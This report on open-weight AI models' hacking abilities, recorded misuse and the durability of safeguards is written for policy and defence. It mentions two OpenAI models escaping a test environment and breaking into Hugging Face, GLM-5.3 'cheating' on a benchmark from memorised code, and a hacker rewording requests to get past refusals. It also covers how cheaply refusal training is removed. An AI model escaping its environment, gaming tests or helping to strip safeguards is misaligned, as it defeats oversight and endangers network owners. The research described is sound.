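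## What can attackers do with open-weight models?

The best open-weight models can break into small simulated company networks without human help, and one of them has built working attacks on a real web browser. In tests, they do about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Criminals and state-backed groups have used open models against real targets, but the damage documented so far is limited. The best-known large attack used a closed model.

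### Why coding skill carries over

Attacking computer systems takes many of the same skills as coding. Many break-ins start with a mistake in a program, such as accepting more input than it has room for or failing to check who is asking for a file. To find such a mistake, a model has to read a lot of code and work out how it behaves in cases the programmer didn't foresee, as it does when it repairs a bug. An exploit is itself a small program, and writing one means trying something, reading the error and trying again. Breaking into a network takes many steps at a command line, much like agentic coding. Because a computer can check whether an attack worked, developers can train this skill with reinforcement learning, as they do for coding.

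Z.ai's GLM-5.3, from August 2026, improved at both kinds of work at once. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reproduces these scores from the developer's model card:

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | General command-line work | 4.6 | 28.3 |
| CyberGym | Finding flaws | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench | Building exploits for known flaws | 24.4 | 54.4 |

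Z.ai wrote that GLM-5.3's hacking abilities had developed faster than it expected. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, so these abilities weren't purely a side effect of better coding. Kimi K3 was close to the best closed models at coding but far behind them at writing exploits, so coding skill evidently carries over only partly to hacking.

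GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher on CyberGym than the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But tests of finding flaws in open-source code can overstate the ability of a model that saw the code in training. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can find a planted flaw by noticing what changed, but it can't find a flaw in the original that way. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so this is a stronger reason to doubt the absolute scores than the comparison between models.

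### The British tests of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published its first comparison of open and closed models' hacking abilities in July 2026. The comparison used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a skill such as cryptography or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Eighteen of the tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight require an expert with at least ten years of practice. Each model had five attempts at each task.

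The institute also tested whether models can carry out a whole attack on a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network. The range, called The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts inside the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, which the institute thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

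| Open model | Closed model at its level, narrow tasks | Closed model at its level, range | Cost of a full range run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older | $1.19 |

Based on these results, the institute estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The estimate fits GLM-5.2, whose hacking ability CAISI also judged to be similar to that of Opus 4.6. It understates the lag for V4 Pro, which did worse on the range than a seven-month-old model that had not itself been at the frontier.

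The institute gives less weight to the range results because it has few ranges. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan. It made no special effort to find the best settings for open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

A full range run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85, enough for 71 runs with V4 Pro. Extra runs don't help if the model can never complete a step, but V4 Pro's lower price makes easy attacks very cheap. On narrow tasks that both models solved every time, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

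### Kimi K3 and the exploit gap

Later in July, UK AISI and CAISI published their joint test of Kimi K3. They used ExploitBench, which contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the fix, and builds the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for each of 16 milestones it reaches, from crashing the program to running any code on the target (arbitrary code execution).

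Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of cyberattack ability and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The gap was widest at the most dangerous milestone, arbitrary code execution, which K3 never achieved in the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven of theirs. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Even a low rate matters, because an attacker can try again or move on to another victim.

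Irregular's tests gave similar results. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model to complete one of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. Closed models had first done so only in early 2026. K3 found no confirmed vulnerability in Irregular's hardest suite, which uses real software. GLM-5.3 later completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once each.

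### From a published fix to a working attack

Developers of open-source software often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update that contains it. During this interval, called the patch gap, anyone can read the fix and work out which flaw it repairs while users' computers are still vulnerable. Exploiting the gap used to take a lot of time and expertise.

In October 2026, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), working for Epoch AI, reported in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could do this on its own. For each Firefox version, they gave the model up to 48 hours and the information that was public when the version came out. It built a working attack on all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. The attacks would copy a file from the computer of anyone who opened the attacker's web page, even if they didn't click on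 anything. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

The $1,000 excludes preparation. The team spent more than $100,000 in total on Firefox, including early tests and building a realistic offline environment, so a newcomer would probably pay much more for a first success. The attacks on the latest versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed it on October 27, which should make similar attacks harder.

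GLM-5.3 scored 54% on ExploitBench, which tests one component of Chrome, but it failed to break into the whole browser. The team also spent about $100,000 on that attempt. The Firefox result is still the clearest evidence that an open model can threaten software people use.

The six-to-seven-month cybersecurity lag mentioned earlier is for GLM-5.3, then the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). That is at the long end of the British range.

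### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5

On December 8, 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* reported results from three new ranges with better security than The Last Ones. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and restricts access to it. The details below come from Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026).

| Range | Conditions | K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
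|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Starts inside a small network with antivirus on every machine | Completed 3 of 10 | Completed 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Starts outside with no password; machines patched, apart from one vulnerable website | Completed 1 of 10 | Never completed; reached step 21 of 23 at best |
| Zero Energy | No planted route and no known weakness | Completed 0 of 12 | Completed 0 of 12 |

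Mythos 5 ran with its safeguards off, while K3.1 Pro ran as Moonshot offers it. K3.1 Pro refused no requests, even though Moonshot had deliberately reduced its hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

The finding that the two models were comparable on three ranges is weaker than it sounds, because both failed every attempt on the third and could still differ a lot there. The evidence for parity comes from the first two, where K3.1 Pro succeeded four times and Mythos 5 succeeded twice. The institute says that so few attempts can't rule out modest differences, and it didn't test exploit development, K3's weak point. But the tests do show that a model anyone can download got through a small network with ordinary protection more than once.

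Each successful run cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, the average cost per success, including failures, is about $140 on Doing Life and $420 on the advanced version. Both amounts are small compared with what a criminal could demand from a company whose network has stopped working.

Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro about four and a half months after Mythos 5, so the institute considers the lag broadly unchanged. The lag could also reasonably be counted from April, when Anthropic gave selected partners Mythos Preview. Epoch AI describes Mythos 5 as only a modest improvement on Mythos Preview at hacking. If Mythos Preview would have done about as well on these ranges, the lag to the release of K3.1 Pro's weights was almost seven months.

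### What simulated networks leave out

These ranges have no defenders to watch for intruders, disconnect infected machines or change passwords, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. On a real network, an agent that tries thousands of actions might lose its access within minutes. The Last Ones and both Doing Life ranges also contain a planted route to the goal, so there is one for a persistent model to find. The new ranges don't include cloud services, which most companies use. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) quotes the institute as writing, "Neither range necessarily shows a model could compromise a well-defended network."

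In other ways the ranges understate the danger. A model in a range has to break into one particular network, but a criminal can scan thousands, choose the weakest, and step in when the model gets stuck. Many small businesses, schools and clinics have nobody watching their networks at night, so a range without defenders may be realistic for them.

### Biology

Much less is known about whether open models could help someone make a biological weapon. The best recent evaluation is in CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2. CAISI asked the model a private set of sensitive biological questions and graded how fully it complied and how much relevant detail it gave. GLM-5.2 answered more questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models.

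CAISI didn't grade whether the answers were correct. Some could contain errors that would set an attacker back, and some of the correct ones might be in any textbook. GLM-5.2 has broad scientific knowledge. It scored 91% on GPQA, close to Mythos Preview's 93%. But making a pathogen also takes laboratory skill and materials. OpenAI came closer to measuring dangerous ability in 2025, when it fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm and tested it, but gpt-oss is a much weaker model. The biological risk from current open models is therefore mostly unmeasured, and UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from the cyber results.

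### Recorded attacks with open models

In the clearest case, an attacker connected DeepSeek to an agent program that fetched exploits from GitHub and ran attacks on its own. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the attacker's exposed working files and described the case in *DeepSeek Ran Autonomous Cyberattacks That Claude and OpenAI Safety Controls Blocked*. Unit 42 considered this "a functional, end-to-end autonomous offensive capability", but said the campaign had limited impact.

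The same attacker had also set up Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, but used them only for harmless work. This fits the view that safeguards on closed models push attackers towards open ones, but doesn't prove it. The ten entries in the Claude Code history were things like connectivity tests, so the attacker may never have asked Claude to help with an attack. The attacker also may not have needed open weights, since DeepSeek sells access through its own API.

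The evidence that open-weight models lead to more attacks is weaker. The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 found that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for routine work and malware development. The headline of the OECD's *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026) attributes the increase to DeepSeek. But according to OODA Loop, TeamT5 couldn't always identify which model the hackers had used, and the OECD entry also mentions Claude Code and ChatGPT. The groups might also have increased their attacks without AI.

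Some reports show only that hackers are interested in open-weight models. In June, a consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026).

### Recorded misuse of closed models

More of the known cases involve closed models. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers linked to China had used Claude Code to automate attacks on about 30 organisations in North America, Europe and Asia. Anthropic, as quoted in OSS Malta's *AI-Fueled Cyberattack*, described the campaign as the first documented large cyberattack carried out with minimal human supervision.

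Google has reported many smaller uses of Gemini. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that an Iranian group used AI models to look up email addresses and research targets' business partners, and that a North Korean group used Gemini to profile valuable targets. One malware family sent requests to Gemini's API to generate its next piece of code. Google also investigated Xanthorox, a criminal service that was advertised as an independent model but ran on commercial APIs whose safeguards the sellers had bypassed. Google disables the accounts it links to attackers.

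Anthropic and Google know about the cases involving their models because they host the models and can read the requests, so the longer list does not show that closed models are more dangerous. When an attacker runs an open model on rented chips, no developer sees the requests, and investigators usually have only what they find on the victim's machines. Unit 42 learned which model the attacker in its case used because the attacker left files exposed. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese attacks harder to detect and punish, and open weights would add to that problem.

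The known cases show that attackers use both open and API-only models, and that a host's safeguards don't stop every attacker. These cases aren't enough to tell how many attacks involve open models, or how many would have failed without one. The absence of a catastrophe isn't very reassuring either. Sceptics of Anthropic's warnings point out that GPT-5.5 roughly matched Mythos Preview on several hacking tests and that its public launch led to no disaster. But OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 with safeguards, and open models have been this capable only since the autumn of 2026.

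### The lag as preparation time

If open models reach a closed model's hacking ability about five months later, defenders who have the closed model can spend those months using it to find and fix flaws. After that, attackers have a similar tool, and no host can cut off their access to it.

Mozilla has used the time to find and fix security bugs. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox, 14 of them serious, in two weeks in early 2026, and that Mozilla sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April with Mythos Preview, about as many as in the previous 14 months. Across Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected defenders, Mythos Preview helped find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

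This head start lasted less than five months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on August 28. Z.ai had announced the model two weeks earlier and used the delay to strengthen its safeguards. In Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making this claim, but the Firefox experiment supports it.

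Users have less time to install fixes than the full lag. Suppose the lag is five months, finding the flaws takes one month, and writing and testing the fixes takes another. Users then have three months to install them. That is enough for a browser that updates itself, but not for a hospital with old equipment that it can switch off only once a year. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI similarly says that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

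Fixing flaws faster also creates more patch gaps like the ones GLM-5.3 exploited in Firefox. If a fix is public for a week before users get it and an exploit takes two days to build, users are exposed for five days. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and shortening the wait between a browser's test and public versions. Firefox and Chrome already update every week.

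Defenders also benefit from open models. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026). Hugging Face's security team first tried to investigate with a closed American model, but its safeguards hindered the work. The team used the open model GLM-5.2 instead, Fortune (2026) reported. An open model may be the best tool available to a small organisation that can't join a programme like Glasswing, though attackers will have access to the same model.

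Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match the current best closed models during 2027. Those closed models include GPT-6 Astra, which broke into Zero Energy, the range where both K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 failed. GPT-6 Astra was already available in October 2026, so with a lag of four to seven months, attackers would have an open model of that strength by about May 2027, though the American chip rule could delay this.

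## Can safeguards survive once weights are public?

Safeguards that a company runs around a model, such as monitoring, classifiers and account bans, stop working once someone runs the weights elsewhere. Refusals trained into the model remain in the weights, but people who have the weights can remove them cheaply. The most durable safeguard so far is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In experiments with small models, this worked fairly well for biological knowledge. Moonshot tried it for hacking in Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model lost only a little of its ability.

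### Safeguards that need a host

A developer can publish a classifier, as Mistral did in 2026 with Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. This helps a school or company that wants the protection, but other users can leave it out.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, describe 16 unsolved problems, several of which concern ways to give users more than an API while keeping some control:

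- The developer could keep some of the model's layers on its own server. The two parts then have to exchange data for every token, which is slow, and nobody knows how easily users could reconstruct the missing layers of a large model.
- It could lock the model to special secure chips, which few users have.
- It could publish the weights in encrypted form and encrypt each user's input itself. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of weights, and K3 has at least 28,000 times as many.

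None of these is an open-weight release in the usual sense, because the user can't run the whole model independently. The survey treats them as possible steps toward a full release.

### What GLM-5.2 refuses

In 2026, the non-profit SaferAI tested whether Z.ai's GLM-5.2 would refuse tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology (which has both peaceful and harmful uses). The model refused none of them, The Next Web reported. Claude Opus 4.7, the closed model in the comparison, refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it.

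CAISI got a better result from GLM-5.2 on one test. The model refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests CAISI wrote, even when CAISI added publicly known prompts for getting around refusals. But it never refused on 10 tasks that involved building an exploit step by step with no stated malicious purpose. SaferAI's tasks were probably more like these exploit-building tasks, which are also a better guide to misuse because an attacker has no reason to say what an exploit is for.

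Some of Opus's refusals in this comparison may come from the classifiers that Anthropic puts around the model for its customers, while anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets only the weights. Consistent refusal also obstructs defenders, as Hugging Face found when it investigated its own break-in.

Built-in safeguards are more useful when they protect the person running the model, because that person has good reason to keep them. CAISI tried 31 publicly known ways of hijacking an agent through emails, calendar entries and documents, and none worked on GLM-5.2. The model also held out longer than other open models against attacks CAISI tailored to it, though not as long as the closed American models.

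### Why refusals are easy to remove

Refusal training mostly changes how a model responds, not what it knows. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, describes this training as a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. A small amount of further training can remove the wrapper, even by accident, as when a company fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose.

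Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. They also report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

Z.ai spent two weeks strengthening GLM-5.3's safeguards before publishing the weights, but removing those safeguards costs about $1,200 (Vonk, 2026, *Open weights, no brakes*). People who can't remove them can often download a version that someone else has modified. Refusals in an open-weight model can therefore prevent accidents and discourage casual misuse, but they won't stop a criminal group.

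### Training a model to resist changes

Some researchers try to train models so that a dangerous ability is hard to recover, not just hidden. One method, circuit breaking, fine-tunes the model so that harmless examples produce the same internal activations as before, while harmful examples produce activations unrelated to the original ones. The model can then no longer process the harmful subject properly. Other methods simulate attacks during training and reward the model for withstanding them.

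Researchers usually measure resistance by the number of fine-tuning steps a defence withstands, where each step adjusts the model's weights once using a batch of examples. Developers of new defences often report that their methods withstand thousands of examples or more. But according to Casper and colleagues, even the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers test them. Those that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

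*TamperBench* (2026) compares 21 open-weight models, some with such defences added, under nine kinds of attack. It describes a "crisis" in the field because researchers use such different attacks and measures that their results are hard to reproduce or compare. A defence that stops one kind of attack may fail against another, so a developer's own test is weak evidence that a defence works unless it covers many kinds. Most developers report no such test, and Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer published the results of fine-tuning it for harm before release.

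For now, tamper-resistant training delays attackers only briefly. It may be worth adding if it does no damage, but it doesn't make a dangerous model safe to publish.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can try to keep a model from revealing dangerous knowledge by removing that knowledge from its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens. The models differed mainly in which documents the researchers had removed. The researchers targeted biology that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

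The filter had two stages:

1. Software searched every document for technical terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. It kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was more than 90% of the total.
2. A small classifier judged whether each remaining document covered the unwanted subject or just ordinary biology.

Running the classifier took less than 1% as much computation as training the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in the final phase. When they used the classifier in the final phase, they removed 5.0% of that phase's documents.

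Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the standard multiple-choice test, so the researchers removed questions that models could guess from the answers alone. They also had the models rate each answer without seeing the others, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss on tests of everyday reasoning, reading comprehension and 53 subjects outside biology.

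They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by training them on about 300 million tokens of text about it. The models still resisted after roughly 10,000 steps, more than ten times as many as models with circuit breaking or similar defences had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the subject.

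The full attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, and a larger model would take longer. The other times in the table are scaled down from those 17 hours.

| Safeguard | Fine-tuning it withstands | Time on a model of this size |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training and unlearning | Dozens of steps | Minutes |
| The best tamper-resistant training | Several hundred steps | Around an hour |
| Filtered training data | About 10,000 steps | 17 hours |

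At the rental price of $4.29 per chip per hour, those 17 hours cost about $150. Computing is clearly not much of an obstacle, and O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount". They think the main obstacle is finding good training text. The benchmark and datasets they used had cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would take more expertise to collect. Finding text is a plausible obstacle for a lone novice, but less so for a state. Nobody has measured how much text an attacker would need.

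### What a filtered model can still do

The filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when they could read the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, so it complements filtering, but no combination of the methods withstood attacks that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

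How much this matters depends on whether the user or the model finds the text. Someone who already has the right paper may not need a model to read it, but an agent with a search tool could find the paper for someone who doesn't have it. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, so a model that knows nothing about a subject may search it badly. According to Casper and colleagues, nobody has tested this directly in large models.

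The team also tried teaching the model false information about the subject. This barely slowed relearning, and it often increased the model's score, perhaps because even false biology taught it enough vocabulary to guess better.

Filtering also seems to work for some kinds of harm and not others. Removing toxic text from training data has not reliably made models harder to turn toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on knowledge than on tendencies, because precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to obey from almost anywhere.

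### Does filtering work in larger models?

The evidence is mixed. OpenAI's researchers found that a filter had been ineffective in gpt-oss, whose larger version has about 17 times as many weights as the *Deep Ignorance* models. Casper and colleagues take this to suggest that the details of the filter matter, and developers seldom publish them. Larger models may also need stricter filters if they can learn a subject from fewer examples. A developer may not discover that its filter was too weak until the end of a long, expensive training run.

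Rathi and Radford got a more encouraging result in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. According to the summary in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), they tested models of up to 1.8 billion weights, and filtering reduced the unwanted ability more as the models got larger. K3 is about 1,500 times the size of their largest model, so applying the result to K3 is a long extrapolation. Rathi and Radford concede that filtering is hard to get right for knowledge with both good and bad uses, but still consider it safer than safeguards added after training.

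Developers of biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of text, already rely on filtering training data. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and ESM3-open's developers left out many viral proteins. Other researchers have since shown that fine-tuning Evo 2 on the excluded genomes can improve some of its dual-use abilities, so filtering protects less when the missing data is easy to get.

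*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still ranks filtering among the most durable defences, but advises developers not to rely on it alone. That seems right for biology. Filtering could keep a novice from getting expert help with a pathogen if the results hold for larger models, but it wouldn't stop a well-funded group.

### Moonshot's filtered model

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the first large commercial test of filtering training data to limit hacking ability. As Moonshot trained the model further, its ability to write exploits rose steadily. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the increase to security material in the general data used midway through training and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

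Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts, and compared the two on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It succeeds if it can run code of its choice on the target within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

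| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The score rose by 48 points from K3 to K3.1 Pro with filtering and would have risen by 57 without it, so filtering prevented about a sixth of the increase. The effect looks larger when measured by the failure rate, which filtering doubled from 9.5% to 19%. Filtering still would not hinder an attacker much, since DeepSeek's open model scored higher than the filtered one.

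This was a weak test of filtering because the filtering started late. K3.1 Pro has the same base model as K3, so it kept whatever that model had already learned about hacking. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered from the first document. Moonshot also hasn't shown how much fine-tuning it would take to restore the lost ability.

Moonshot's stated aim is only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne. The company says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This standard permits more hacking ability whenever a closed developer releases a better model, even though closed models have a host that monitors users and open models don't. K3.1 Pro later did about as well as Mythos 5 on the British cyber ranges.

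The company still deserves credit for publishing the comparison. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering, but none had explained precisely what they removed or how they checked that the filtering worked.

### Why hacking is harder to filter than biology

A model can lack knowledge of dangerous virology and still be excellent at law, mathematics and programming. Hacking skills overlap far more with the abilities customers pay for, since fixing a bug takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting it.

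Five sixths of K3.1 Pro's improvement remained despite Moonshot's filter. Some of it probably came from ordinary programming practice, and some from security material that the filter missed, but the published figures don't show how much came from each. Kimi K3 was good at coding but poor at exploits, so the two skills aren't identical, and a better filter might remove more of the improvement.

But a stricter filter would also remove more useful text. The *Deep Ignorance* filters removed a lot of harmless biology as a precaution. An equally broad filter for hacking would remove bug reports, discussions of passwords and much of the writing about how operating systems work. The resulting model would write less secure code and be less useful to defenders. Casper and colleagues list filtering out harmful abilities this closely intertwined with useful ones as an open problem.

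Lost hacking skill is probably also easier to restore than lost knowledge of dangerous biology. Someone who wants to teach a model dangerous biology needs text written by experts, and can't easily check the model's answers without a laboratory. A model can learn hacking through practice, as GLM-5.3 did, with a computer checking the results. Training a model this way takes more skill and computing power than removing refusals, but far less than training a frontier model from scratch.

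Filtering can therefore make an open coding model somewhat worse at hacking, and may keep it from being the best hacking tool available. No current method seems able to remove most of a model's hacking ability while keeping it good at programming. A developer that considers that ability too dangerous to share has to keep the weights private.

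## At what capability should weights be withheld?

Developers, researchers and governments have not agreed on a capability at which a model's weights should stay private. They have proposed five main kinds of limit:

| Limit | The developer withholds the weights if |
|---|---|
| Training compute | training took more than a set amount of computation |
| Benchmark score | the model scores above a set level on a chosen test |
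| Dangerous capability | tests show that the model could seriously help someone cause grave harm |
| Marginal risk | the release would add too much to what attackers can already do |
| Delay | a closed model first reached the same level less than a set time ago |

A limit on dangerous capability seems the most defensible rule, as long as the developer tests what the model can do after an attacker has altered it. Assessing marginal risk helps show whether withholding a model would achieve anything, but using it as the only rule lets the total danger grow with every release.

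### Two early positions

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made an influential early case for withholding some weights. They thought the models of the time arguably could not enable the most extreme harms, such as new biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. But they expected some models in the near future to be too risky to open, "at least initially".

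Seger and colleagues accepted that publishing ordinary software helps defenders more than attackers, because outsiders find flaws and the maintainers fix them. They expected model weights to be different, because flaws in a model take longer to find and often have no simple fix, and attackers can fine-tune the model. They wanted developers to consider less risky ways of getting the benefits of openness, such as staged release and special access for researchers. They thought a withheld model might become safe to publish later, once society had better defences. They left the exact limit for developers, standards bodies and open-source communities to work out together.

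Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, asked how much open models add to dangers that already exist. They call this addition the marginal risk. A model that can describe a dangerous virus adds little if the same description is on the internet. Their method has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
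2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Judge how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier misuse studies against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. In their own analysis, open models considerably worsened the problem of fake sexual images of real people, which users were already making in large numbers and defenders had few ways to stop. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws.

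Both groups want developers to assess risks before a release, but they emphasize different things when evidence is missing. Seger and colleagues recommend caution with a highly capable model because nobody can undo the release. Kapoor and colleagues consider a claim of added danger unproven until someone has compared the model with the alternatives, though they don't treat missing evidence as proof of safety.

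### Applying the six steps to GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai published in August 2026, is a good test case because outside researchers have measured what it can do.

1. Threat: a small criminal group reads a newly published security fix for a browser, works out which flaw it repairs and attacks people who haven't received the update.
2. Existing risk: skilled people could already do this, though slowly. Kimi K3, whose weights came out a month earlier, was much worse than GLM-5.3 at building browser exploits. Closed models could help too. Uren, in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker in Ethiopia who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The two models flagged only ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions, and the hacker got past those by rewording the requests.
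3. Existing defences: the main browsers update themselves every week, and their makers pay people who report flaws.
4. Added risk: the Firefox experiment showed that GLM-5.3 can do this cheaply for one major browser, though it failed against Chrome. No host can cut off an attacker who runs it privately.
5. Ease of defence: browser makers can keep fixes private until they ship. Organisations that update their software once a year have no such quick remedy. Defenders can use GLM-5.3 as well.
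6. Uncertainty: the researchers who attacked Firefox were experts with a large budget. Nobody has shown that a criminal group could do the same.

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attacker who had successfully used an open model to automate the search for software flaws. Their low estimate of the risk also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. By August 2026 their method would give a higher estimate, at least for software whose users are slow to update.

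Two people could agree on every step above and still disagree about whether Z.ai should have published the model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method provides no way to weigh added risk against the benefits of release, and that it doesn't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### Limits based on compute or benchmark scores

A compute limit is much simpler to apply. The developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts, so it can plan for the limit. Some laws use compute for this reason. But compute and size are poor guides to danger. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that some of the ten most downloaded open text models were about 400 times as large as others. A size limit can separate models that far apart, but not Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, which share a base model even though K3.1 Pro is far better at building exploits.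 A compute limit would separate them only if the extra training happened to exceed the limit.

A benchmark score measures ability more directly, but a model's trained refusals can hide that ability. The released version of OpenAI's gpt-oss scored zero on a set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI trained the refusals away, the model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%, an ability that a limit based on the released model's score would have missed.

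### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss for the worst case

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the High level if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help towards making a known biological threat, beyond what they could get otherwise.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company asked before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach High capability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI therefore combined a limit on dangerous capability with a test of marginal risk.

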